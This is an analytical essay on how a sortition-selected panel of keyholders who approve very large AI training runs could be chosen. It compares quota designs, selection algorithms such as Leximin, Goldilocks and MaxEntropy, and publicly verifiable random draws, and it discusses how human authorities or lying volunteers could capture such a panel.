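In practice, lotteries often include a volunteer who is almost certain to be selected. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) compared four selection algorithms on 47 real assembly lotteries. With each algorithm, the volunteer most likely to be chosen in the median lottery had a selection probability that rounded to 1.000.

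### Characteristics, targets and bounds

Organisers usually set quotas on gender, age, ethnicity and education, and on what *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) calls "some measure of political opinion". The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined had between four and eight quota categories. Quotas cannot cover every combination of characteristics, a problem that *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) raises. Six characteristics with three values each produce 729 combined groups, far more than any panel can seat. Organisers must therefore omit some characteristics, and an authority that wants a compliant panel would omit whichever one best predicts compliance.

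To find out which characteristics the public cares about, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed 1,151 people in Britain pairs of invented assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Each invented member had an even chance of matching the respondent on each characteristic, so the team could measure how much a mismatch lowered a member's chance of being chosen. For a general assembly, supporting a different party lowered it most. For a climate assembly, where the profiles did not mention party, a different level of concern about climate change lowered it most. When a further 576 people saw profiles that included both, party mattered most, followed by climate concern, and every demographic characteristic mattered less.

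The respondents judged individuals, not whole panels, and the qualities people want in a representative may not be the ones that make a panel hard to capture. Still, a keyholder panel that was balanced by age and region but politically lopsided would have trouble winning the respondents' trust.

The organiser then needs population figures to set the targets. Climate Assembly UK took age and gender from 2018 estimates, concern about climate change from a 2019 poll, and ethnicity from the 2011 census, which was more than eight years old when the assembly selected its members. On a small panel, a slight difference between sources can change a group's allocation by a whole seat after rounding. On a panel of 15, a group with 36% of the population is due 5.4 seats, which rounds to five, while a group with 37% is due 5.55, which rounds to six. The sixth seat would give the group enough keyholders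 to block any computation.

The width of the bounds matters for the same reason. Suppose that 40% of the population opposes very large training runs, so opponents are due six seats, and the organiser allows one seat of slack either way. Panels with five or six opponents are then both valid, but only six opponents can block a computation without help from other members. A one-seat difference would be negligible in a 100-person assembly.

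Flanigan and colleagues warn that an algorithm may give a group the lowest permitted number of seats every time. They suggest also requiring that the group hold its proportional number of seats on average across all the panels the algorithm might draw. Setting both bounds at six would be simpler and would guarantee the group six seats on every panel, but it would leave fewer valid panels, and too many exact quotas can leave none. Exact bounds are probably still the better choice for a group whose veto depends on a single seat.

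### Groups without a quota

A lottery among the whole population represents every group on average, including groups that nobody thought of. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues, if Bruce Springsteen's lyrics shaped the politics of 8% of the public, they would also have shaped the politics of about eight members of a 100-person panel. Once people can decline, only groups with quotas are guaranteed seats. Combinations of those groups, such as young women, are not guaranteed any, as Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. A panel of 15 can meet its quotas of seven women and five people under 35 even if all five young people are men.

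Organisers sometimes hope that quotas on one characteristic will take care of another. Kalayci and colleagues tested this with climate concern. They treated their 1,151 respondents as a pool, drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four sets of quotas, and compared each panel with the pool using

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell} \left| \text{panel share}_{\ell} - \text{pool share}_{\ell} \right|$$

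where *ℓ* runs over the levels of concern. The error is the fraction of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for the two to match.

| Quotas on | Average error | Seats out of place (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic characteristics | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

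Party and climate concern were moderately correlated in this pool, yet the party quotas barely helped. This is weaker evidence against party quotas than it seems, because the team compared the panels with the pool rather than the British population. The quotas therefore had no skew to correct, only chance variation. In a real pool, a party quota can correct part of the skew relative to the population.

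A party quota may correct only a small part of the bias. In the earlier pool, 7% of compliant people and 3% of others accepted, and half the volunteers were compliant. Suppose 40% of the population supports the governing party, and half of its supporters are compliant, compared with a sixth of everyone else. Supporters then make up 48% of the pool. A party quota cuts them back to 6 of the 15 seats, but the average compliant share of the panel falls only from 50% to 47%. The chance of a controlling panel falls from 15% to about 9%, which is still more than 20 times the honest figure. The quota restores the balance between the parties, but compliant people within each party were still likelier to volunteer. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, is therefore fair in saying that organisers use quotas to "supposedly compensate"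 for unrepresentative volunteers.

de Azevedo and Gölz ran a similar test on a collection of 86 real lotteries. They removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and calculated how often the resulting panels would have met the missing quotas anyway. With the algorithms that many organisers now use, the answer for some categories was never. Other algorithms did better, so the protection of these groups depends partly on who chooses the algorithm.

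### Climate Assembly UK's quota on opinion

The surest way to balance a panel's opinions is to set quotas for them, as Climate Assembly UK did. Its organisers took their targets from an Ipsos MORI poll on how concerned people were about climate change, and asked everyone who answered the invitation about their own attitude. The table compares the 110 people Climate Assembly UK reported selecting with a strictly proportional panel.

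| Concern about climate change | Share of UK population | Proportional seats | People selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.7 | 1 |

The organisers of Climate Assembly UK chose 105 people to match the population and used five more places for very small groups and for groups with a high risk of dropping out. They reported that the two least concerned groups together had about three seats more than their share. That is correct, but the assembly had only about half the expected number of people who were not concerned at all, perhaps because few of them volunteered. An organiser can therefore claim to have over-represented sceptics even when the firmest ones are under-represented. Outsiders can see this only because the assembly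 published its question, its targets and its results.

An opinion quota also controls only the views members start with. Involve, the charity that ran the meetings, reports that 46% of members were "very concerned" when the assembly began in January 2020 and 56% when it ended in May. A year later the figure was 72%, although national opinion had hardly changed. Such a shift is not a failure in an assembly, which meets to learn and then makes recommendations. But keyholders with two-year terms would still be signing after their views had changed, so an authority that didn't get the quota it wanted could use the briefings to try to change members' views.

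### A quota on attitudes to AI

People with strong views about AI are presumably more likely to volunteer for a panel that controls it. Flanigan and colleagues mention a related risk, that a panel on AI regulation chosen for technical knowledge would be too young, too educated and too comfortable with technology. Quotas on age and education would reduce some of that imbalance. But judging by the evidence about climate concern, they would do little to balance attitudes, which bear more directly on whether a keyholder signs. A quota on attitudes would also let the public check that neither enthusiasts nor opponents had taken over the panel.

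The objections to quotas based on opinion are more serious for keyholders than for an assembly. Nobody can verify an opinion, so volunteers may misreport theirs to improve their chances. The organiser would also need to record what each volunteer thinks about AI, which would give the selecting authority, or anyone who steals the file, a rough list of who would sign. "Concern about AI" could also refer to lost jobs, faked videos or human extinction, and someone who worries about jobs might still approve a training run for medical research.

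Whoever writes the survey question would have considerable power. Suppose that one reasonable wording finds 40% of the public opposed to very large training runs, and another, which mentions new medicines, finds 30%. These figures are invented, but differences of this size are easy to imagine. Opponents would get six of the 15 seats at 40%, enough to block any run if they vote together, but only four or five at 30%, which is too few.

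Therefore, neither the selecting authority nor a company that wants its computations approved should write the question. Climate Assembly UK set a better precedent by using a polling firm's figures. For keyholders, the safest choice would be a question that an independent pollster or statistical office had asked several times before anyone planned to allocate seats with it. If no such question exists, the panel is probably better off without the quota, because a new question would let its author decide which side gets a veto.

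### Changing the quotas after seeing the pool

In the model that Flanigan and colleagues set out in 2020, organisers must commit to the panel size, the number of invitations, the characteristics and the quota bounds before selection starts. A legislature could go further and put the quotas in a statute, as some American states do with party seats on the commissions that draw electoral districts. In both cases, whoever sets the quotas does not yet know which volunteers they will help.

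An authority that has seen the pool of volunteers can look up what its preferred candidates have in common and add a quota for that. Each new quota reduces the number of valid panels, so the authority can keep adding quotas until only a handful of panels remain, all of them acceptable to it, and then hold a properly random draw among those.

A pool may contain no panel that meets fixed quotas. The Center for Climate Assemblies, which organises assemblies, had exact targets for a panel of 75, but no panel drawn from its pool of 825 people could meet them all. It had ranked the targets by importance, so when Flanigan and colleagues used the data in their study, they loosened the lowest-ranked target just enough to make a valid panel possible.

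A law could adopt the same rule, which would leave the authority almost nothing to decide. Otherwise, if three seats require security experience and only two people who have it volunteer, the authority could send more letters, give the third seat to anybody, or count police work as security experience. These options lead to different panels, and an authority that knows the volunteers' names can work out which panel it prefers. A rule written in advance might require the authority to send more letters first, to people chosen by the same public draw as the original recipients, and then to reduce the three seats to two. It should forbid changing the definition of security experience.

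A legislature can write self-serving quotas too, but it acts in public and before anyone has volunteered, which gives its opponents time to object. The figures in a statute also go out of date. This problem is easier to fix, because the law can name a source, such as the latest census, and a rounding rule instead of the numbers themselves. Adjusting quotas after people volunteer fits them to the actual pool, and a published order for relaxing the quotas keeps most of that advantage.

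The authority might also claim that no valid panel exists when its software has merely failed to find one. The algorithm that de Azevedo and Gölz built found no panel within 20 minutes for 8 of their 86 lotteries. They plan to add it to Panelot, a free website for selecting panels, where organisers will see which characteristics are hard to satisfy and can adapt their quotas if the algorithm fails. This is sensible for an ordinary assembly, but in a keyholder draw it would give the authority a technical excuse to rewrite the quotas after seeing who had volunteered. Before relaxing any quota, the authority should have to give outside auditors the volunteers' characteristics, without their names, so that the auditors can try to disprove the claim by finding a valid panel.

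## How the selection algorithm chooses a panel

Even strict quotas usually leave an enormous number of valid panels, and the selection algorithm determines how likely each one is. Two algorithms can use the same pool, the same quotas and a fairly drawn random number and still differ greatly in how often a given group of allies ends up on the panel together.

### A lottery over panels

Every selection algorithm amounts to a lottery in which the tickets are whole panels. If *λ*(*S*) is the probability that the algorithm picks panel *S*, a volunteer's selection probability is the total for all the panels that include that volunteer:

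$$\pi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda(S)$$

Each panel has *k* seats, so the selection probabilities of the *n* volunteers add up to *k* and average *k*/*n*. For 15 keyholders from a pool of 100, the average is 15%. Because of the quotas, some volunteers have a higher chance than that and others a lower one.

Finding a valid panel is also hard. With three or more characteristics, no known method does it quickly for every possible pool and set of quotas. The organisers who wrote the first selection software were mostly trying to find any valid panel, and gave little attention to the selection probabilities.

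### The greedy method

The older programs fill the panel one seat at a time. They draw each member at random from the volunteers who seem unlikely, by some rule of thumb, to make the quotas hard to meet later. For instance, if the panel still needs two rural members and only three rural volunteers remain, a sensible rule would fill those seats soon. The selection probabilities are a by-product of the rule, and nobody sets them.

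Flanigan and colleagues (2021) measured these probabilities for Legacy, a greedy algorithm that had been used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies. They ran it 10,000 times on each of ten pools from real assemblies and counted how often it selected each volunteer. In nine of the ten pools, at least one volunteer had almost no chance of being selected. The table shows the results for five of the pools under both Legacy and Leximin, the replacement the team proposed.

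| Organiser | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation, largest pool | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Sortition Foundation, smallest panel | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
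| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The volunteers with the lowest chances of selection tended to have many characteristics that were too common in the pool. People like that volunteer more readily, but not by enough to offset their lower chances, according to a rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues. In the typical pool, the average volunteer was over 100 times as likely to be selected as the unluckiest one. To make up for that, people like the unluckiest volunteer would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when 2 to 5% of people accept an invitation.

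A keyholder panel chosen this way could therefore almost exclude, say, well-educated city dwellers with a strong interest in technology, even though no rule mentions them. An authority that wanted to keep them off the panel would only need to continue using old software.

### Leximin

Leximin makes the lowest selection probability as high as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on up the list. The difficulty is that there are far too many valid panels to consider them all. Flanigan and colleagues get round it with a technique called column generation:

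1. Start with a small collection of valid panels.
2. Work out which probabilities for these panels give the fairest result.
3. Search for the valid panel that would improve fairness the most, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new panel helps, then draw one panel using the final probabilities.

Leximin took 67 minutes on a laptop for the largest of the ten pools and less than five minutes for most of the others. The lowest selection probability it gave anyone in each pool was between 26% and 65% of the average. In the median pool, Legacy gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance of selection than Leximin gave anyone. Much current practice dates from this study. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels, and organisers in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had also adopted it.

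### Volunteers who lie about themselves

Quotas reward volunteers for some lies, whichever algorithm the organiser uses. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a climate panel of ten that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about the subject. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being chosen. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance.

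The same lie can remove a veto from a keyholder panel. Suppose six of the 15 seats are reserved for opponents of very large training runs, which is just enough to block a computation, and 12 real opponents volunteer. If one compliant person also claims to be an opponent, 13 people compete for the six seats. The impostor gets a seat 46% of the time, which leaves the real opponents one vote short of a veto. With two impostors, the real opponents lose at least one seat 69% of the time.

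Leximin has its own weakness, because it raises low probabilities without regard to how high the others go. Suppose the quotas require exactly eight graduates and exactly eight people who are worried about AI. The pool of 100 contains 40 worried graduates, 35 unworried non-graduates and 25 unworried graduates. Everyone who is worried is also a graduate, so the eight worried panelists fill all eight graduate seats. The 25 unworried graduates therefore cannot serve, and everyone else has a 20% chance.

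If one worried graduate leaves the degree off the form, the 25 can serve, one at a time, but only on panels that include the supposed non-graduate. If the liar's selection probability is *q*, each of the 25 has a probability of *q*/25. Leximin maximizes this by setting *q* to 1, which guarantees the liar a seat.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues use a pool much like this one to prove that, under Leximin, a volunteer can go from no chance of selection to certain selection by lying, however large the pool is. They also tested simple lies on data from eight real assemblies, copying each pool until it was at least 100 times the size of the panel. Leximin remained highly vulnerable to a volunteer who lied about only one characteristic. It was also vulnerable to a volunteer who claimed the scarcest value of every characteristic, which someone could do without knowing the algorithm, by guessing who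 tends not to volunteer.

An alternative, which later work calls Minimax, makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. Volunteers in a large pool then gain little by lying. But because the algorithm limits only the highest probability, it can leave some volunteers with no chance of selection, as happened to at least one volunteer in each of the eight datasets.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which keeps probabilities from being either too high or too low. It minimises

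$$\frac{\text{highest probability}}{\text{average}} + \frac{\text{average}}{\text{lowest probability}}$$

In the example with the hidden degree, the average probability is 0.15, the highest is *q* and the lowest is *q*/25. The expression becomes *q*/0.15 + 3.75/*q*, which is smallest at *q* = 0.75. The table compares the three algorithms and also includes a pool of 1,000 with the same proportions and a single liar.

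| | Liar's chance, pool of 100 | Each unworried graduate's chance, pool of 100 | Liar's chance, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody lies | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Leximin | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Goldilocks | 75% | 3% | 24% |
| Minimax | 20% | 0.8% | 2% |

This is an extreme case, and Goldilocks did much better on real data. Baharav and Flanigan found that in seven of nine pools, its lowest and highest selection probabilities were each within 10% of the best any algorithm could achieve for that probability alone. In its worst pool, Goldilocks's highest probability was 38% above the minimum possible, while Leximin's was three and a half times the minimum.

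They also proved limits on how much a group of *c* liars can gain in a pool of *n*. When every combination of characteristics in the pool is common, Goldilocks keeps the increase in any one liar's chance of selection to the order of √*c*/*n*, whereas under Leximin it can be of the order of *c*/*n*. If a tenth of the pool lies, the limit on each liar's gain shrinks under Goldilocks as the pool grows, but the gain may not shrink under Leximin. The proof assumes that every honest volunteer could serve on some valid panel. All nine real pools met this condition, but the hidden-degree example does not.

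Both papers calculate what volunteers could gain by lying, but neither measures how often they do it. More people would presumably lie to become keyholders than to join an advisory assembly, because a keyholder could be offered a large bribe, while an assembly member gets a few weekends of participation and some influence. Checking documents would catch only some of them, because an organiser can ask for proof of a degree but would find it much harder to prove that someone doesn't have one.

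### Who serves with whom

An algorithm could give every volunteer a fair individual chance and still be dangerous, because meeting a signature threshold depends on which people are chosen together. Suppose an authority has to choose two people from A, B, C and D. It could toss a coin between the pairs AB and CD, or draw one of the six possible pairs at random. Each person has a 50% chance either way, but A and B serve together half the time with the coin toss and a sixth of the time with the random draw. If a computation needs both signatures and A and B are allies, they are three times as likely to control it with the coin toss as with the random draw.

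The gap is much wider on a larger panel. Take a pool of 100 volunteers, 30 of them compliant, with 15 seats, a threshold of 10 and no quotas. If every possible panel is equally likely, the chance of at least 10 compliant members is about 0.17%. (This is below the earlier 0.4% because each compliant person selected leaves fewer in a small pool.)

An authority that knew who the 30 were could design a different lottery. With probability 45%, it draws 10 of the compliant volunteers and five others, and with probability 55% it draws 15 others. The individual chances are

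$$\text{compliant: } \frac{0.45 \times 10}{30} = 15\% \qquad \text{others: } \frac{0.45 \times 5 + 0.55 \times 15}{70} = 15\%$$

Everyone has exactly the average chance of being selected, but the authority controls the panel 45% of the time, about 270 times as often as under the uniform draw. An inspector who checked only individual probabilities would conclude that the lottery is perfectly fair.

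A milder version of this can occur without anyone intending it. Many different lotteries over panels produce the same individual probabilities, and column generation stops at the first one it reaches. That lottery typically uses very few panels. A theorem in geometry implies that a pool of *n* volunteers never needs more than *n* panels, so 100 panels are enough for a pool of 100, out of as many as 2.5 × 10^17 possible panels. De Azevedo and Gölz warn that such a short list can make some volunteers' selections extremely correlated. Two people might serve together on every panel that includes either of them, only because of how someone wrote the software.

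Organisers can add rules against particular combinations of panel members. Flanigan and colleagues mention a ban on two members of the same household, and a keyholder scheme might extend it to coworkers. Such rules work only for connections the organisers know about.

### MaxEntropy

MaxEntropy, the algorithm that de Azevedo and Gölz published in April 2026, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. It is named after entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random result is, which is highest when all the possibilities have the same probability. They define the lottery by a procedure anyone can follow: draw the right number of volunteers completely at random, and if they don't meet all the quotas, put everyone back and draw again until a panel does.

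Done literally, this could take longer than anyone can wait, since valid panels may be a minute fraction of all the possible ones. MaxEntropy gets the same result faster by counting. It goes through the volunteers in order, and for each one it compares the number of valid panels that include this person with the number that don't, given the choices made so far. If *φ*(*i*, *z*) is the number of ways to complete a valid panel using volunteers *i* to *n*, when the people already chosen have the combined characteristics *z*, then

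$$\varphi(i, z) = \varphi(i+1,\, z + w_i) + \varphi(i+1,\, z)$$

where *wᵢ* stands for the characteristics of volunteer *i*. The first term counts the panels that include *i* and the second counts the panels that leave *i* out. The algorithm includes *i* with probability equal to the first term divided by the total, which makes every valid panel equally likely at the end.

A simple version of this count would need about 3 × 10^29 steps for a modest assembly. de Azevedo and Gölz reduce the work by grouping identical volunteers and discarding dead ends early. They also count with only some of the quotas and use the draw-and-check method for the rest. The program failed on eight of 86 real lotteries, and two of the 78 successes needed a time limit of 90 minutes instead of 20. For 68 of the successes, it produced more than 100,000 panels, enough to estimate the selection probabilities accurately.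 Six of the eight failures were panels of 82 people with eight categories of quotas. The program succeeded on the three smallest panels, which had 13, 13 and 15 seats, and this is encouraging for a keyholder panel of 15.

They then compared the algorithms on the real lotteries that all of them could handle. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures how unequal the volunteers' chances of selection are, with 0 meaning that everyone has the same chance. The variety score reflects how many different combinations of characteristics appear on the same panel, and higher is better.

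| Average over real lotteries | Legacy | Leximin | Goldilocks | MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest selection probability | 2.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Highest selection probability | 87.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| Variety score | 0.908 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.914 |

The first three rows cover 47 lotteries and the last covers 39. MaxEntropy is less fair to individuals than Leximin or Goldilocks, but its panels are more varied. A second version, FairMaxEntropy, is meant to combine fairness with variety. The organiser gives it target probabilities, such as those from Leximin, and it searches for the most random lottery that matches them. With Leximin's probabilities, it raised the variety score from 0.823 to 0.910. But it is slower, and with those targets it finished for only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

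Plain MaxEntropy is probably the better choice for keyholders. A volunteer with a 3% chance of selection instead of 8% has a mild grievance, but a lottery that keeps putting the same people together could give them control of the computations. MaxEntropy also makes any two volunteers with the same recorded characteristics equally likely to serve alongside any third person, so an authority cannot arrange for its allies to serve together unless something in the recorded data sets them apart.

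MaxEntropy also offers some protection against lying, though less than the theory seems to suggest. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that a liar's gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the pool grows, which is the best possible rate. But the bound in their proof contains a constant that grows very quickly with the size of the panel. For 15 seats, even if each type of volunteer needed to fill a panel makes up more than a fifth of the pool, the bound falls below 100% only when the pool exceeds 450 billion people. Actual gains are far smaller than the bound. In the hidden-degree example, MaxEntropy would select the liar 60% of the time from the pool of 100 and 9% of the time from the pool of 1,000. Both figures are lower than under Goldilocks and higher than under Minimax.

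### How much discretion is left

de Azevedo and Gölz claim that their method "leaves no room for discretion by the organizers or algorithm". The argument is that equalising individual chances leaves many possible lotteries, while maximising entropy leaves exactly one, which follows entirely from the quotas and the pool. They add that organisers must already justify the quotas.

This is correct about the last step, and it is an advantage. Two honest organisers who use MaxEntropy with the same inputs will run the same lottery, and a third party can check that they did. With Leximin, they could both follow the rules and still run different lotteries.

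The inputs still leave a great deal of room for manipulation. MaxEntropy stays as close to a uniform draw from the pool as the quotas permit, so it reproduces any skew that the quotas don't correct. If the invitations produce a pool of 100 with 50 compliant volunteers instead of 30, and the quotas are unrelated to compliance, the chance of a controlling panel rises from 0.17% to 13%. MaxEntropy also can't correct for quotas that the authority has tailored to the pool.

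Organisers also choose the algorithm. Panelot, the website that is to offer MaxEntropy, will list it as one option among several. When quotas are loose, this choice can decide who holds a veto. In the earlier example, opponents of very large training runs were due six of the 15 seats, but the organiser allowed anywhere from five to seven. Suppose opponents are reluctant to volunteer and make up only 20 of the 100 people in the pool. With five seats, each opponent has a 25% chance of selection and everyone else has 12.5%. More seats for opponents would widen that gap, so Leximin and Goldilocks both give them five every time, which is too few to block a computation on their own.

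MaxEntropy gives a different answer, because some of the valid panels have six or seven opponents:

| Opponents on the panel | Leximin or Goldilocks | MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (cannot block alone) | 100% | 69% |
| 6 (can block) | 0% | 24% |
| 7 (can block) | 0% | 6% |

Opponents get a veto in about 31% of draws under MaxEntropy and in none under the other two algorithms. All three favour panels that resemble the pool, which disadvantages the group the quota is meant to protect. An authority that knew this could remove the veto by allowing one seat of slack and choosing Leximin on grounds of fairness, and both decisions would look like good practice. If the quota were exactly six, all three algorithms would give the same result.

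A law that sets up a keyholder panel should therefore specify the algorithm and software version as well as the quotas. It should also specify what happens when people drop out, since these algorithms assume that the selected members turn up. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes an algorithm that accounts for dropouts when it picks the panel, instead of relying on alternates.

### From a computed lottery to a numbered list

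Few people will trust a program that picks 15 names in private. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organiser, of by for*, turn Leximin's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels numbered from 000 to 999. A panel can appear on such a list more than once, in proportion to its probability. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them. Someone on 150 panels had a 15% chance of being selected, which anyone can understand without knowing how the algorithm works. Lottery machines then drew three digits in front of an online audience, and the panel with that number was selected.

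The list is only approximate because each panel's probability must be rounded to a whole number of thousandths. Baharav and Flanigan cite a proof that the rounding can always be done so that no volunteer's selection probability changes by more than the order of *k*/*m*, where *k* is the number of seats and *m* is the length of the list. For 15 seats and 1,000 panels, that is around 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters to someone with a 15% chance but could leave someone with a 1% chance on no panel. This is easy to fix, since adding a fourth digit makes the list ten times as long and the possible error a tenth as large. The loss of fairness is also usually smaller in practice than the theory allows. Flanigan and colleagues saw no meaningful loss in Michigan, and Baharav and Flanigan report little or none for Goldilocks on real data.

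A list costs more accuracy with MaxEntropy, which spreads its probability over far too many panels to write down. The organiser has to run the algorithm *m* times and list the results. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, no volunteer's share of the list then differs from the true selection probability by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For a pool of 100 and a 1% risk of failure (*δ* = 0.01), the limit is 7 percentage points with 1,000 panels and 2.2 points with 10,000. A keyholder draw that used MaxEntropy would need at least four digits. Drawing 10,000 panels honestly and then picking one at random gives exactly the same chances as running the algorithm once, so the sampling does not introduce bias.

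That depends on the authority having made the list honestly, and the public draw cannot show whether it did. For example, a list of 1,000 panels could reproduce the 45% lottery described earlier. It would have 450 panels with 10 compliant members and 550 with none, and each of the 100 volunteers could appear on exactly 150 panels. Every volunteer could confirm that they appeared as often as everyone else, and could watch a machine draw three digits fairly.

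Catching this requires examining whole panels. Auditors could count how often each pair of volunteers appears together, since allies would share panels unusually often. In the 45% lottery, two compliant volunteers would appear together on about 47 panels on average, compared with about 21 in an honest list. Better still, the authority could publish the software and the seed it used to generate the list, so that anyone with the pool data could reproduce the same 1,000 panels. The authority must not choose the seed itself, or it could generate many lists in private and publish the one it liked best. The seed should therefore come from an unpredictable random number, separate from the digits that later pick the winning panel.

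## Public draws and random numbers announced in advance

An authority that controls the seed can choose the panel even if every other step of the selection is honest. The two usual protections are to hold the draw in front of witnesses or to take the seed from a future event that the authority does not control. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has used both methods to fill its nominating committee, which proposes people for the organisation's leadership posts.

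### Drawing names out of a container

The IETF draws the ten voting members of its nominations committee by lot from volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) reports that a member of the clergy picked the first three committees by drawing slips of paper from a container, and that the chair's spouse drew the slips for the fourth. Since 1997 the IETF has used a calculation that anyone can repeat.

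Witnesses to a draw of slips can confirm that someone drew a slip and that the chair read out the name on it, but not easily that every volunteer's slip was in the container, or that the slips felt alike and were properly mixed. A trusted picker guards only against cheating by the picker, and a spouse is less reassuring on that point than a stranger.

Many older lotteries also advertised that the picker chose blind. Bern called its version the "blind lot" and Fribourg the "blind election", as Chollet and Fontaine (2017) report in *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe*. They find that all the places covered in their volume used the lot partly to fight corruption, but add that people sometimes overestimate how well it does this.

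A lottery machine has the same limits as a container of slips. The audience sees the numbers drawn but can't check the software or the weight of the balls. Inspectors can examine the machine and run thousands of test draws, but they then have to be sure that nobody tampers with it before the real draw. Nobody can detect a bias from the result, because a single panel is too small a sample.

### Names from lottery numbers

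Under the IETF's method, nobody needs to be in the room. As Eastlake describes it, the person running the selection works through these steps:

1. Publish a numbered list of the eligible volunteers, early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it.
2. Publish the exact algorithm and name the sources of randomness, which must be public events that have not happened yet, such as particular lottery draws.
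3. When the results are out, write them as a single line of text in a fixed format.
4. Feed that line into a hash function, together with a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one for each pick. Each hash is a very large number.
5. Divide the first hash by the number of people on the list. The remainder plus one gives the position of the first person selected. Remove that person, divide the second hash by the number of people left, and so on.
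6. Publish the results and the workings, with a deadline for complaints.

A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character changes the whole result in a way nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Hashing also corrects for uneven sources. For example, low numbers win horse races more often than high ones because not every race has a full field, but the remainders of the hashes are spread almost perfectly evenly.

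Eastlake's worked example has 25 volunteers, among them several dwarfs and deadly sins. The sources are two fictional state lotteries and a day of horse races. The first lottery produces 9319, the winning horses are 2, 5, 12, 8 and 10, and the second lottery produces 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The rules put each set in ascending order, add a full stop after every number and end each source with a slash:

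`9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./`

The hash function is MD5, an old standard that most programming languages include. For each pick, the counter goes at both ends of the line as two bytes. The table shows three of the ten picks, with the hashes in hexadecimal (digits 0 to 9, then A to F).

| Pick | Hash | People left | Remainder | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 990DD0A5692A029A98B5E01AA28F3459 | 25 | 16 | 17th on the list, Lee |
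| 2nd | 3691E55CB63FCC37914430B2F70B5EC6 | 24 | 6 | 7th of those left, Doc |
| 10th | 31CB111C4A4EBE9287CEAE16FE51B909 | 16 | 9 | 10th of those left, Pandora |

The first two divisions need a calculator that handles very large numbers, but anyone can do the last one by eye. Dividing a hexadecimal number by 16 leaves a remainder equal to its final digit, which here is 9, so the seat goes to the tenth person remaining. Numbers 2, 7 and 8 are already off the list, so that person is number 13, Pandora.

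The IETF still selects its committee this way. In July 2026 there were 168 volunteers, and the seed came from lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) lists the winning numbers, the line of text and every hash. The first hash leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 168, so the first seat went to volunteer number 21.

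No more than two committee members may have the same affiliation. That year, five of the first 13 people drawn worked for Huawei companies, so the chair skipped three of them and went further down the list to fill the ten seats. Five out of 13 is no sign of a rigged draw. If Huawei had supplied a quarter of the volunteers, the expected number would be 3.25, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The IETF can enforce its cap because it knows the volunteers' affiliations, but nobody can cap the number of compliant keyholders without knowing who they are.

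A keyholder draw has quotas, so it needs a more complicated selection algorithm than picking one name after another. The method still works if every random number the algorithm uses comes from the hashes, and the counter lets them supply as many as needed. If the program also takes random numbers from the computer's clock or operating system, nobody else can reproduce the panel, and the authority can rerun the program until it gets a panel it likes.

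### A thousand private tries

In the continuing example, 30% of a large pool are compliant and an honest draw gives the authority a controlling panel with probability *p* = 0.0037. If it can test *m* seeds in private, the chance that at least one of them produces such a panel is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

This is about 7% with 20 seeds and about 97% with 1,000. Both figures are somewhat lower for the pool of 100 with 30 compliant volunteers and no quotas, where *p* is 0.0017.

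| Seeds tried | Large pool | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 7% | 3% |
| 100 | 31% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 81% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

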